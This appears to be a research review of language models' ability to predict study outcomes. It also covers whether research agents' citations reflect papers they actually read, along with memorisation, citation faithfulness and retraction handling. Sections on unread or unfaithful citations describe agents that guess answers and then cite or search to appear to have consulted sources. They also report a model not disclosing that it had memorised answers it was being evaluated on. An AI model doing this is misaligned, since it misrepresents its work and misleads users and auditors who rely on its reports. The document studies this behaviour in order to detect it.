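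### Real or altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. Each pair contains an abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and a copy in which neuroscientists changed the outcome but kept the text coherent.

Fifteen models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated expertise on an item raised the human figure to 66.2%. BrainGPT, a model trained further on neuroscience papers, reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

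Luo and colleagues calculated how improbable each version of the abstract was under the model (its perplexity) and counted the more probable one as the model's choice, so the models didn't state their answers. Research agents run on tuned models, and in this study the versions tuned for conversation did worse than the originals.

When the researchers supplied only the sentences that differed between the two versions, the models did much worse, so they must have used the background and methods too. Authors usually finish their background section after they know the result, so it may contain clues to the answer. An agent filling in a missing result may have the same background, but it doesn't get two finished versions to compare.

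### Picking the better method

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods from AI research, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked them to predict which one did better on more benchmarks. The best system combined paper retrieval with a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right.

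GPT-4.1 without that training scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than chance. But they asked each question twice, with the order of the methods swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, so the models without the training may have known something but been easily swayed by the order.

The human comparison used 45 pairs from language processing. A majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 of them (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%), a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. Counting only the best-performing expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%.

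Related papers helped the model only when it was given more than their abstracts. On 600 of the test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the whole papers. Wen and colleagues found that abstracts alone biased the model towards older methods. Reading 15 abstracts about similar drugs may likewise not help an agent guess how trelozine did, though drug research is very different from the field they tested.

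### Direction and size in social science

Ashokkumar and colleagues ran the largest test of effect-size predictions in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary participants and the text that real participants had read, and had it simulate the imaginary participants' answers. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect.

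The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85. But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains in a commentary.

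A model's predictions can correlate strongly with the real results and still be far too large, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the true value. A researcher could use those predictions to pick the best message, but an agent that reported that the message changed opinions by 6 points would be badly wrong.

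Human forecasts also overestimated the effects, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to those of pooled experts. Results can be very different for a single study. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

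Models have also chosen among possible outcomes for published field experiments, which test people in ordinary life instead of in a survey. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 got about 78% of these choices right. It did worse on research about gender and research done outside Western countries.

### Direction and size in machine learning

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tests the most recent models. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. The researchers ran the changed programs, then asked five models to predict the new scores. Each model received the task, the current program and its score, the idea behind the change and the exact change to the code. The study did not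 compare the models' predictions with people's.

| Model | Correct direction | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the results. Kimi K3 got the direction of the change right more than two times in three, but the sizes it predicted had little to do with how much the score changed. Performance also varied widely by task. For Astra, R² ranged from 0.81 on one competition to 0.02 on another.

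Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When a score changed by 2 standard deviations of the changes on that task, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Scaling the predictions up for this reason would be a mistake, because a very large change is often partly luck, which no forecaster could foresee. Even ideal predictions therefore look too small when grouped by the size of the actual change.

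Someone who has only the prediction needs the slope of outcomes against predictions, which is R²/*b*, where *b* is the slope of predictions against outcomes. This is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models. Each extra unit of predicted change went with only 0.6 to 0.8 units of actual change. By this measure, the predictions were too large, as they were in social science.

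### Answers without options

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) probably sets the hardest version of the problem. Experts turned recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions, each describing the experimental set-up and the measurements taken. About 40% are multiple choice, 32% need a written explanation and 28% need a number within a range that experts considered reasonable.

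The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts got about 20%. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on written answers and lowest on numerical ones. If each multiple-choice question has one right answer among three or four options, someone who guessed on those and missed everything else would score 10% to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models.

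Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background first. An agent that writes out background on a topic before guessing a study's result may therefore guess less accurately.

Question format probably explains much of the gap between the models' 81% on BrainBench and 20% on SciPredict, because human experts' scores differ by a similar amount, from 63% to 20%. Most SciPredict questions don't show the correct answer for the model to recognise. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more predictable neuroscience is than chemistry.

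### Had the models already met the results?

If a paper was in a model's training data, the test may measure memory instead of prediction. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says any benchmark built from past events carries this risk, as well as the risk that later information leaks into the question itself. The studies differ a lot in how well they rule out memorization.

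| Study | Check | How convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Looked for memorised wording; compared papers from early and late 2023 | Fairly, against recitation; less so against ordinary exposure |
| Wen and colleagues | At least one method in each pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training cut-off; also tested 35 unpublished ideas | Very, for the unpublished ideas, but there were few of them |
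| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Scored separately the studies that nobody had published or posted by the cut-off | Very |
| Bansal and colleagues | Ran the experiments themselves | Very, for the results; the competitions are public |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Used papers from after 31 March 2025, with web search off | Fairly; weaker for the newest models |

Luo and colleagues' wording test compares how well the model predicts a passage with how well ordinary software compresses it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict probably appeared in the training data many times. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

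But the training data for some of the models is public, and for those models the test gave similar values for papers known to be in the data and papers known to be absent. The test can therefore detect text that a model has memorized, but not a paper that appeared only once in its training data. The comparison by date is better evidence. The models did no better on earlier papers, even though those were more likely to have had a preprint in the training data.

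The trained system was 63.6% accurate on Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas, down from 77% on the main test. Some of the drop could be because the main test included results the model had already seen. It could also be due to chance, or because the unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI, were harder to judge.

In social science, Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results of unpublished studies, which the model could not have memorized. This was slightly above the overall correlation of 0.85, and is strong evidence that GPT-4 was predicting results rather than recalling them.

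Bansal and colleagues' results were new, so no model could have memorised them. But people have discussed what works in Kaggle competitions for years, and a model may have learned from those discussions that a certain technique helps on a certain dataset. SciPredict's low scores make prior exposure to the papers less of a concern, since a model that had memorised them should have scored higher.

These checks matter less for an agent than for a scientist choosing experiments. An agent mostly cites papers that already exist, and it may have memorized the results of famous ones, so its guesses about those could be better than these studies suggest.

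### Where guesses fail

Language models are weak at predicting null results. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) had three models act as participants in 156 published psychology experiments. When the original experiment had found no effect, the models produced a statistically significant one 68% to 83% of the time. These effects weren't necessarily large, because simulated participants may give less varied answers than people do, which makes small differences significant.

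The published record may also teach models to expect success. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) calls the problem the "null result gap" and defines it, for hypotheses in the published literature, as

Δ = Pr(the literature presents the hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true).

In its hypothetical example, papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful but 36% are true, so the gap is 56 percentage points.

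This bias makes a scientist's predictions worse, but it mostly improves an agent's guesses about what a paper reports, because most papers report success. In the illustration, an agent that always guessed "it worked" would guess correctly for 92% of papers and be wrong about every null result. Despite the agent's high average accuracy, readers would get an account of the field that left out its failures.

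Models don't always lean towards success. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the untrained models' estimates were too low on average. A general rule to discount positive guesses would have made these estimates worse.

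Surprising results are harder to study, because someone has to decide what was expected. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Predictive Credit*. They had DeepSeek V4 models forecast the effects of changes to machine learning programs, and fixed the main forecasts before looking at any outcomes. The models predicted the direction of effects about as accurately as a rule that always picks the more common direction. A forecaster like this is wrong when the result is unusual, and unusual results are often the reason to cite a paper.

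Training on outcomes may reduce the problem. Wen and colleagues tested their system on pairs of methods in which the more mathematically complex one was worse. The complexity often misled the human experts but not the trained model.

Models are also worse at predicting subgroup findings. In the 156 psychology experiments, they reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. A claim that trelozine works better in people with frequent migraine is an interaction. The models also did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics, and the effects they produced were about two to three times too large on the scale the study used. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others.

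### Does the model know when it is guessing well?

On BrainBench, the models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence as the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts, but a research agent doesn't compute or report that gap. Models' written statements of their own confidence have proved much less useful.

Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and to rate how predictable the result was without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever ratings they gave. The human experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models also did better on questions the experts rated more predictable, so a chemist's rating would be a better guide than the model's own to whether the model's guess is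 right.

Igoe and colleagues found that models can rank hypotheses without giving sensible probabilities. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would assign the true one a higher probability about three times in four. But neither model's Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, 1 or 0) was significantly better than 0.25, the score from answering 50% every time.

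The researchers then trained a much smaller open model to give better probabilities, and its best version scored 0.177. When they trained on two areas of biology and tested on a third, the probabilities stayed on about the right scale, but the model became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. Training an agent to be less sure of its guesses is probably easier than training it to guess well in a new field.

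The ranges that models predict have the same weakness. In one of Ning and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the outcomes but contained only 51.4%. When the model also had a written explanation of why the change should work, its ranges were wider but contained only 49.3%.

Asking the model twice doesn't solve this. In another experiment, supplying an explanation made repeated forecasts 64.5% closer to each other but barely changed their average error. An explanation taken from a different run of the experiment brought the forecasts together nearly as much. Agreement between several models is also weak evidence, because models tend to find the same questions hard. On BrainBench, question difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and human experts.

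### With only a title or an abstract

The models in these experiments had the full methods, the code or the exact text that participants read. None had to infer a paper's findings from its title alone. An agent that does would probably score lower typically, at least on papers it doesn't remember.

Two of the studies come close to the missing test. Bansal and colleagues had the models repeat their predictions without the code change. R² fell for the three strongest models, but most of the differences were small enough to be noise, so a one-sentence idea may contain much of what a model needs to rank machine learning changes. Igoe and colleagues asked models for a probability given only the hypothesis, which is about as much as many titles contain. Every model's estimate moved towards the right answer as the model received more evidence.

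*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test that would suit medical papers well. Models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the drug, disease, hypothesis, phase and design, and researchers would compare these estimates with the actual outcomes. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about trials that failed, but it reports no results. To cover research agents, the test would also need a condition in which models see only the title, and an option to answer "cannot tell".

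An agent with only the title of the trelozine trial could reasonably guess that the drug beat placebo. It would have no basis for a figure of 0.8 days, and the social science results suggest that any figure it gave would probably be too large.

An agent with the abstract already knows the main result, but it has to guess what abstracts tend to leave out, such as rates of side effects, outcomes that didn't change and differences between groups of patients. These are exact numbers, null results and interactions, which models guess worst. When the agent guesses other details correctly, it will be hard to tell whether it read the paper.

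## Why does a correct guess hide an unread paper?

Most citation checks only compare a claim with the cited paper, so a correct guess passes just as a correct reading would.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to explain how parts of a language model work, and researchers compared their explanations with published ones. Claude had memorised at least one of the published explanations, down to the exact components, but didn't mention this while it worked. The comparison alone would have made it look as if Claude had done the research. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) makes the same point about research benchmarks: if a model can remember or guess an answer, a correct answer doesn't show that it consulted the evidence.

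Wrong answers are easier to catch because the cited page often contradicts them, but an agent can give an answer that agrees with the page without having read it. In tests by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly without search, even though the facts had changed after its training.

### Two invented examples

Suppose an agent cites 100 papers it hasn't read, and 85 of them report a positive effect. If it writes "positive" every time, it will be right 85% of the time and wrong about every negative result. Another agent opens all 100 papers but carelessly misreports 15% of the positive results and 15% of the negative ones.

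| | Agent that always guesses "positive" | Careless reader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 85 of 100 | About 85 of 100 |
| Positive results reported correctly | 85 of 85 | About 72 of 85 |
| Negative results reported correctly | 0 of 15 | About 13 of 15 |

The two agents have the same accuracy but make very different mistakes. An auditor who checked ten of the first agent's claims at random would have an 18% chance of finding no errors. Checking a few papers with negative results would reveal that agent's errors immediately.

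The second example concerns a single claim. Suppose an agent is correct 97% of the time when it has read the paper and 85% of the time when it has guessed. An auditor who finds that a claim is correct can update the odds that the agent read the paper:

odds after checking = odds before × P(correct | read) / P(correct | guessed)

The last part is 0.97/0.85, or about 1.14. If the auditor started out 50% sure that the agent had read the paper, a correct claim would raise that to only 53%. A wrong claim would multiply the odds that the agent had guessed by 0.15/0.03, or 5, raising the probability of a guess from 50% to 83%.

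More correct claims would strengthen the evidence that the agent read its papers, but only slowly. If the agent either read all its papers or guessed about all of them, and its errors were independent, ten correct claims would multiply the odds that it had read them by about 3.7. A single wrong claim would outweigh twelve correct ones. Real agents often open some papers and skip others, so a correct claim about one paper may be little evidence that the agent read the next.

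### Why details are a better test

A correct claim is much stronger evidence that the agent read the paper if the claim would have been hard to guess. The table below uses the invented trelozine trial and invented guessing rates, and assumes that the agent is correct 97% of the time after reading the full text.

| Claim | Correct after guessing | A correct claim multiplies the odds of reading by | A wrong claim multiplies the odds of guessing by |
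|---|---|---|---|
| Trelozine beat placebo | 85% | 1.14 | 5 |
| Dizziness was the most common side effect | 40% | 2.4 | 20 |
| 13% of participants stopped trelozine because of side effects | 5% | 19 | 32 |

If the auditor first thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had read the paper, a correct dropout figure would raise that to about 95%, because the figure isn't in the abstract.

But it isn't enough for a detail to be missing from the abstract, as the weaker result for dizziness shows. Even the dropout figure might have come from a snippet or another paper's summary, either of which the auditor could find in the trace. It might also have come from the model's training, which wouldn't appear in the trace.

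### What the model remembers from training

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) tested how much Claude Opus 5 remembered about 849 popular AI papers. They gave it each paper's title, cut at the colon, and asked for the problem, method and findings. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it matched a summary of the paper. The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, near the end of Claude Opus 5's training data.

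Opus 5 probably couldn't have scored 87.9 by guessing. It averaged only 22.7 on a set of 87 papers from May to September 2026 that excluded any paper a tested model seemed to remember. But each of the 849 papers had topped a daily list of popular AI papers, so the model probably remembers much less about ordinary ones. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) explains that how well a model remembers something often depends on how frequently it appeared in the training data.

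Remembering a paper differs from both guessing its findings and reading it. A remembered answer draws on the paper's content or someone else's account of it, so a model may correctly recall a surprising result that it would never have guessed. But without the text, the agent can't quote the paper, search it for qualifications, or confirm that a number belongs to this paper and not a similar one.

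Exact numbers seem especially hard for models to recall. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and main claim of each of 180 papers and asked what it could recall about them. It reported knowledge of 14. None of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value, on a scale where 0.20 counts as a small effect.

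Asking a model whether it remembers a paper isn't very informative. In *PaperScorer* (2026), GPT-5.5 sometimes claimed to remember whether a paper had been accepted for publication, and was right in 50% to 73% of those cases. But it tended to say "accept". When the researchers weighted accepted and rejected papers equally, its accuracy for ICLR, a machine learning conference, was 44%, no better than chance. *EconCausal* (2025) also cautions that a model that can't name a study may still remember its findings.

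A model also can't reliably tell from memory which version of a document a fact came from. If authors corrected a number between a preprint and the published paper, the model may have learned either number or both. Gracia (2026) tested this in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, using official corrections to EU laws. Five models answered 59 questions without seeing the documents. Of the 127 answers that matched one of the two versions, 57 (45%) matched the uncorrected one.

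When Gracia showed the models both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When he added dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. Those models could use version information they were given, but couldn't supply it from memory. An agent likewise has to retrieve the current version of a paper to know whether what it remembers is still correct.

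### Searching to confirm an answer

An agent can search, open a page and still answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5, with no tools and four attempts per question, answered 44.5% of questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. None of the models tested reached 2% without tools on new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days.

When the models could search, more than half of their queries came from their own reasoning rather than from documents they had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the four models tested on their use of evidence used it less than a third of the time. *Glasseek* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions directly, and suggests that a strong model may guess first and search only to verify. The trace would then show an opened page and a correct answer,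 even though the model had guessed the answer before opening the page.

### Did the cited document produce the answer?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the model to make it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might ignore a document that says so, then cite it anyway. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and the answer would look the same as one based on the document.

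Some systems write the answer first and then look for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the system didn't use the documents to write the answer. Systems that write the answer and citations together can produce faithful citations, but aren't guaranteed to. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in legal work, where a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

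To test for unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, an open model, answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then inserted a few words from its answer into a different passage and asked again. If the model cited that passage for the same statement, they took it as a sign that the model was matching words to find something to cite.

When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% applies only to these altered passages, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

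Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the citations it would have made without the added words. For relevant but uncited passages, the resulting rate was 9% to 15% on three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on other web pages.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered one contained those words.

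They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None made clearly fewer unfaithful citations, and one made slightly more on one set of questions. This isn't surprising, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the model cites the document it used. But the agents received fixed passages in this test, so they might behave differently when they search for themselves.

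van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They copied parts of its internal state between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents to see which parts affected whether it added a citation. The decision depended heavily on matching names in the document and the question, and seemed to happen alongside the writing of the answer instead of following from it. They mostly studied simple questions about single facts, so this may not describe how a larger model cites a scientific paper.

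### Changing the facts in a source

A more direct test is to change a fact in the source and see if the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or number in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory. For example, when the altered passages said the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that it began in 1037, and cited two of those passages.

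By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. The four largest of the six models added citations to at least 89% of these answers, about as often as they did to answers based on the passages. All six were small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for the models in commercial research agents.

The rate also depends on how believable the change is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the false one was two to five years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Keeping the original date is arguably sensible when the false one is absurd. The researchers also have to change every copy of the fact. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% after they also changed the passage titles and excluded questions that contained the original value.

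Abbas and colleagues then tried ordinary citation checkers, small models that judge whether a passage supports a claim, but these did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. The researchers attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they have written. But in this experiment the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. With unaltered passages, even a perfect checker couldn't identify answers given from memory, because the passage would support the claim whether or not the model had used it.

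### Does it matter if the claim is true?

One objection is that a true claim with a valid citation harms nobody, because the reader gets the right information and a place to verify it. Human experts also write down what they know and look for references afterwards. Once someone has checked a claim against the current paper, how the agent arrived at it doesn't affect whether it is true. For a definition or a well-known result, opening the paper may not be worth the effort.

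Requiring an agent to have learned every claim from the paper it cites would also be too strict. An agent that expects a positive result, opens the paper and finds one has done nothing wrong, but it should have written something different if the paper had reported no benefit. Models often do change their answers to match the text. Among the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 without any passages. When given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

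However, the objection only applies to claims that turn out to be true, and a reader doesn't know in advance which ones those are. The agent that always writes "positive" does so whatever the paper found, so its report gives no information about that paper. A reader who knows that 85% of such papers are positive should remain 85% sure that this one is. But if the reader assumes that the agent read the paper and reports both kinds of result correctly 97% of the time, they will be more than 99% sure that the result is positive.

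The agent's errors would also all be about the negative results, which may matter most. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe trelozine to a teenager would particularly want to know about a trial in which it didn't help adolescents.

The problem gets worse when the agent combines studies. If 17 of 20 trials found that trelozine worked, an agent that guessed the results would report 20 successes. Seventeen of its citations would be correct, but a reader would have no reason to ask what was different about the other three trials.

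Readers may also treat five citations as five independent pieces of evidence. If the agent guessed what all five papers found, its claims rest on the same assumption about drugs like trelozine and could all be wrong for the same reason. Someone has to read the five papers to get five separate results. Agreement from a second agent may not add much evidence, since different models tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

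## Do agents notice retractions, corrections and new versions?

An agent can read a whole paper, report it accurately and still mislead its user if the journal has since retracted the paper. In May 2025 a journal published a combined analysis of 51 studies, which found that ChatGPT had a "large positive impact" on students' learning. Springer Nature retracted it nearly a year later over discrepancies in the analysis. By then it had more than 500 citations, according to Jacobs in *A major study claiming ChatGPT improves student learning has been retracted*. An agent reading a copy saved before the retraction would find no warning in it.

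### How databases record a change

A retraction withdraws a whole paper, whether for honest error or misconduct. An erratum corrects part of a paper. An expression of concern is an editor's warning that a paper may be unreliable, and a retraction may follow. In all three cases, the journal normally leaves the original in place and publishes a separate notice.

| Database | Retraction | Erratum | Expression of concern | New version |
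|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Labels the paper "Retracted Publication" and links it to the notice | Links the paper to the notice | Links the paper to the notice | Links updated articles, mainly Cochrane reviews |
| Crossref | Links the paper to a notice with its own DOI | Same | Same | Links a preprint to the published paper; each has its own DOI |
| Retraction Watch | Lists the date, the reasons and both identifiers | Lists some | Lists some | Not covered |
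| OpenAlex | Sets a yes/no field | Not in that field | Not in that field | Can hold a preprint and its published version in one record |

The preprint server arXiv numbers the versions of each paper. When a paper is withdrawn, arXiv adds a new version with a withdrawal notice, but the earlier versions stay online, and their PDFs contain no notice of later revisions or the withdrawal.

Some serious changes get a mild label. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, has treated partial retractions as errata since a policy change in 2016, so a partially retracted paper gets no retraction banner. NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* also makes the publisher responsible for updating the PubMed abstract when an erratum affects it. If the publisher doesn't, an agent that reads only the abstract gets the uncorrected text.

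Publishers sometimes change a paper without issuing a notice. Crossref advises against this because it obscures the record. An agent could detect such a change only by comparing the current text with an older copy.

### Where the warning gets lost

A retraction has to pass through several hands before it reaches an agent's report, and it can drop out at each step.

1. The publisher issues a notice and should register it with Crossref. Many don't. Staff at Retraction Watch find missing notices by searching databases and publishers' websites, and Crossref's *Retraction Watch* explains that their database, which Crossref bought in 2023, gets an update every working day.

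2. Other services copy the data, but not always from the same source or at the same time. *Retracted articles* (2026), a post on the forum of the reference manager Zotero, describes a paper that its publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero still showed no warning about four months later. The user suspected that Zotero relied on the Retraction Watch list, which didn't yet include the paper.

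3. A search tool returns some fields from its index and leaves out others. In Crossref's data, a retracted paper's record has an "updated-by" field, and the notice has a matching "update-to" field. An agent that receives only a title, an abstract and a link gets neither. It won't find the notice by looking up the paper's DOI in a tool that ignores these fields, because the notice has a different DOI.

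4. The model writes its answer, and may leave the warning out. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, found that Scite Assistant and Primo Research Assistant, a library search tool, could retrieve a record correctly marked as retracted and then summarise the paper without saying so.

Uploaded files bypass the first three steps. Tay asked several assistants, including Elicit, SciSpace and ChatGPT with the o3 model, to summarise a PDF of a retracted paper. None mentioned the retraction, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Tay's tests are undated but used models from around 2025, so newer models may read such stamps better.

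### Do index records hide retractions?

People often blame the index for missed retractions, and they used to have good reason. An older description of OpenAlex's retraction field, preserved in pub.dev's *isRetracted property*, says it has "high precision but low recall". OpenAlex was usually right when it marked a paper as retracted, but it missed many retractions because the better sources of retraction data weren't open.

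This is now largely out of date. Gracia randomly sampled 400 papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex had records for 397 and flagged 392 of those (98.7%) as retracted. So for most older retractions, the warning is in the index but is lost at a later step.

The figure mostly measures how well OpenAlex copies Retraction Watch's list, because the sample came from Retraction Watch, which also supplies data to OpenAlex. The sample leaves out retractions that Retraction Watch missed. It also excludes recent retractions, which are the most likely to be missing from a stale copy.

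Coverage is lower in other sources. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) found that PubMed flagged 88.8% of the retracted papers that had both a Retraction Watch entry and a PubMed ID. Tesseract Academy, which compared four registers, reports that Crossref's own data and the Retraction Watch database agree on only 72% of the retracted DOIs they list between them. Checking one source is less safe than the OpenAlex result suggests.

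An index can also mark a paper as retracted when it wasn't. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, announced that OpenAlex had done this to about 2,300 works that had only corrections or expressions of concern. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* traces the mistake to the yes/no field, which had merged different kinds of notice. OpenAlex has corrected those records, but an agent should still open the notice before telling a reader that a journal retracted a paper.

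Better retraction data seems to help tools avoid citing retracted papers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four research tools in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in an August test it cited only 5 of the 21. Elicit said it already removed papers that OpenAlex flagged as retracted, so the five it cited may be papers that OpenAlex had missed or that Elicit's copy of the OpenAlex data didn't yet flag.

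### What models know without looking

A model that can't search can learn of a paper's retraction only from its training text, which often doesn't mention it. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific text used to train language models, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,229, roughly a third. In 115 of 145 cases checked (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o would learn from many retracted findings with no mention of the retraction, though Gracia didn't show that any model's mistakes came from this collection.

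Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models without web access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. These papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and their journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training ended, so the retractions had a good chance of being in the training data.

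GPT-OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 retracted papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). All three identified the same 14 papers. Independent guessing would have produced an overlap of about 0.5, so their answers were not all guesses. But the reasons they gave for a retraction were usually wrong. When they answered "no", they often explained that the text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had scanned the abstract instead of recalling anything about the paper.

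Thelwall also gave the models 34,070 papers that no journal had retracted. They produced 28 false positives from titles and abstracts and 55 from full texts, each out of about 49,000 usable answers. He didn't give the models the full texts of the 161 retracted papers, so the study can't show whether full text would have helped them identify more.

Even a rate this low matters, because retracted papers are rare. Suppose one paper in 500 is retracted, and an agent gives such a model the abstracts of 100,000 papers and asks whether each has been retracted. At Thelwall's average rates, the model would identify about 30 of the 200 retracted papers and wrongly label about 57 others as retracted, so about two in three of the papers it flagged would be errors. Some of these errors would be convincing. One model invented a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, with a journal, an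 editor's statement and details of supposed plagiarism.

The models weren't detecting bad science either. In a follow-up, Thelwall asked them whether papers contained "clear errors" of method, and they flagged between 58% and nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and journal. Asking a model whether a paper seems sound therefore can't replace an agent's check of the paper's status.

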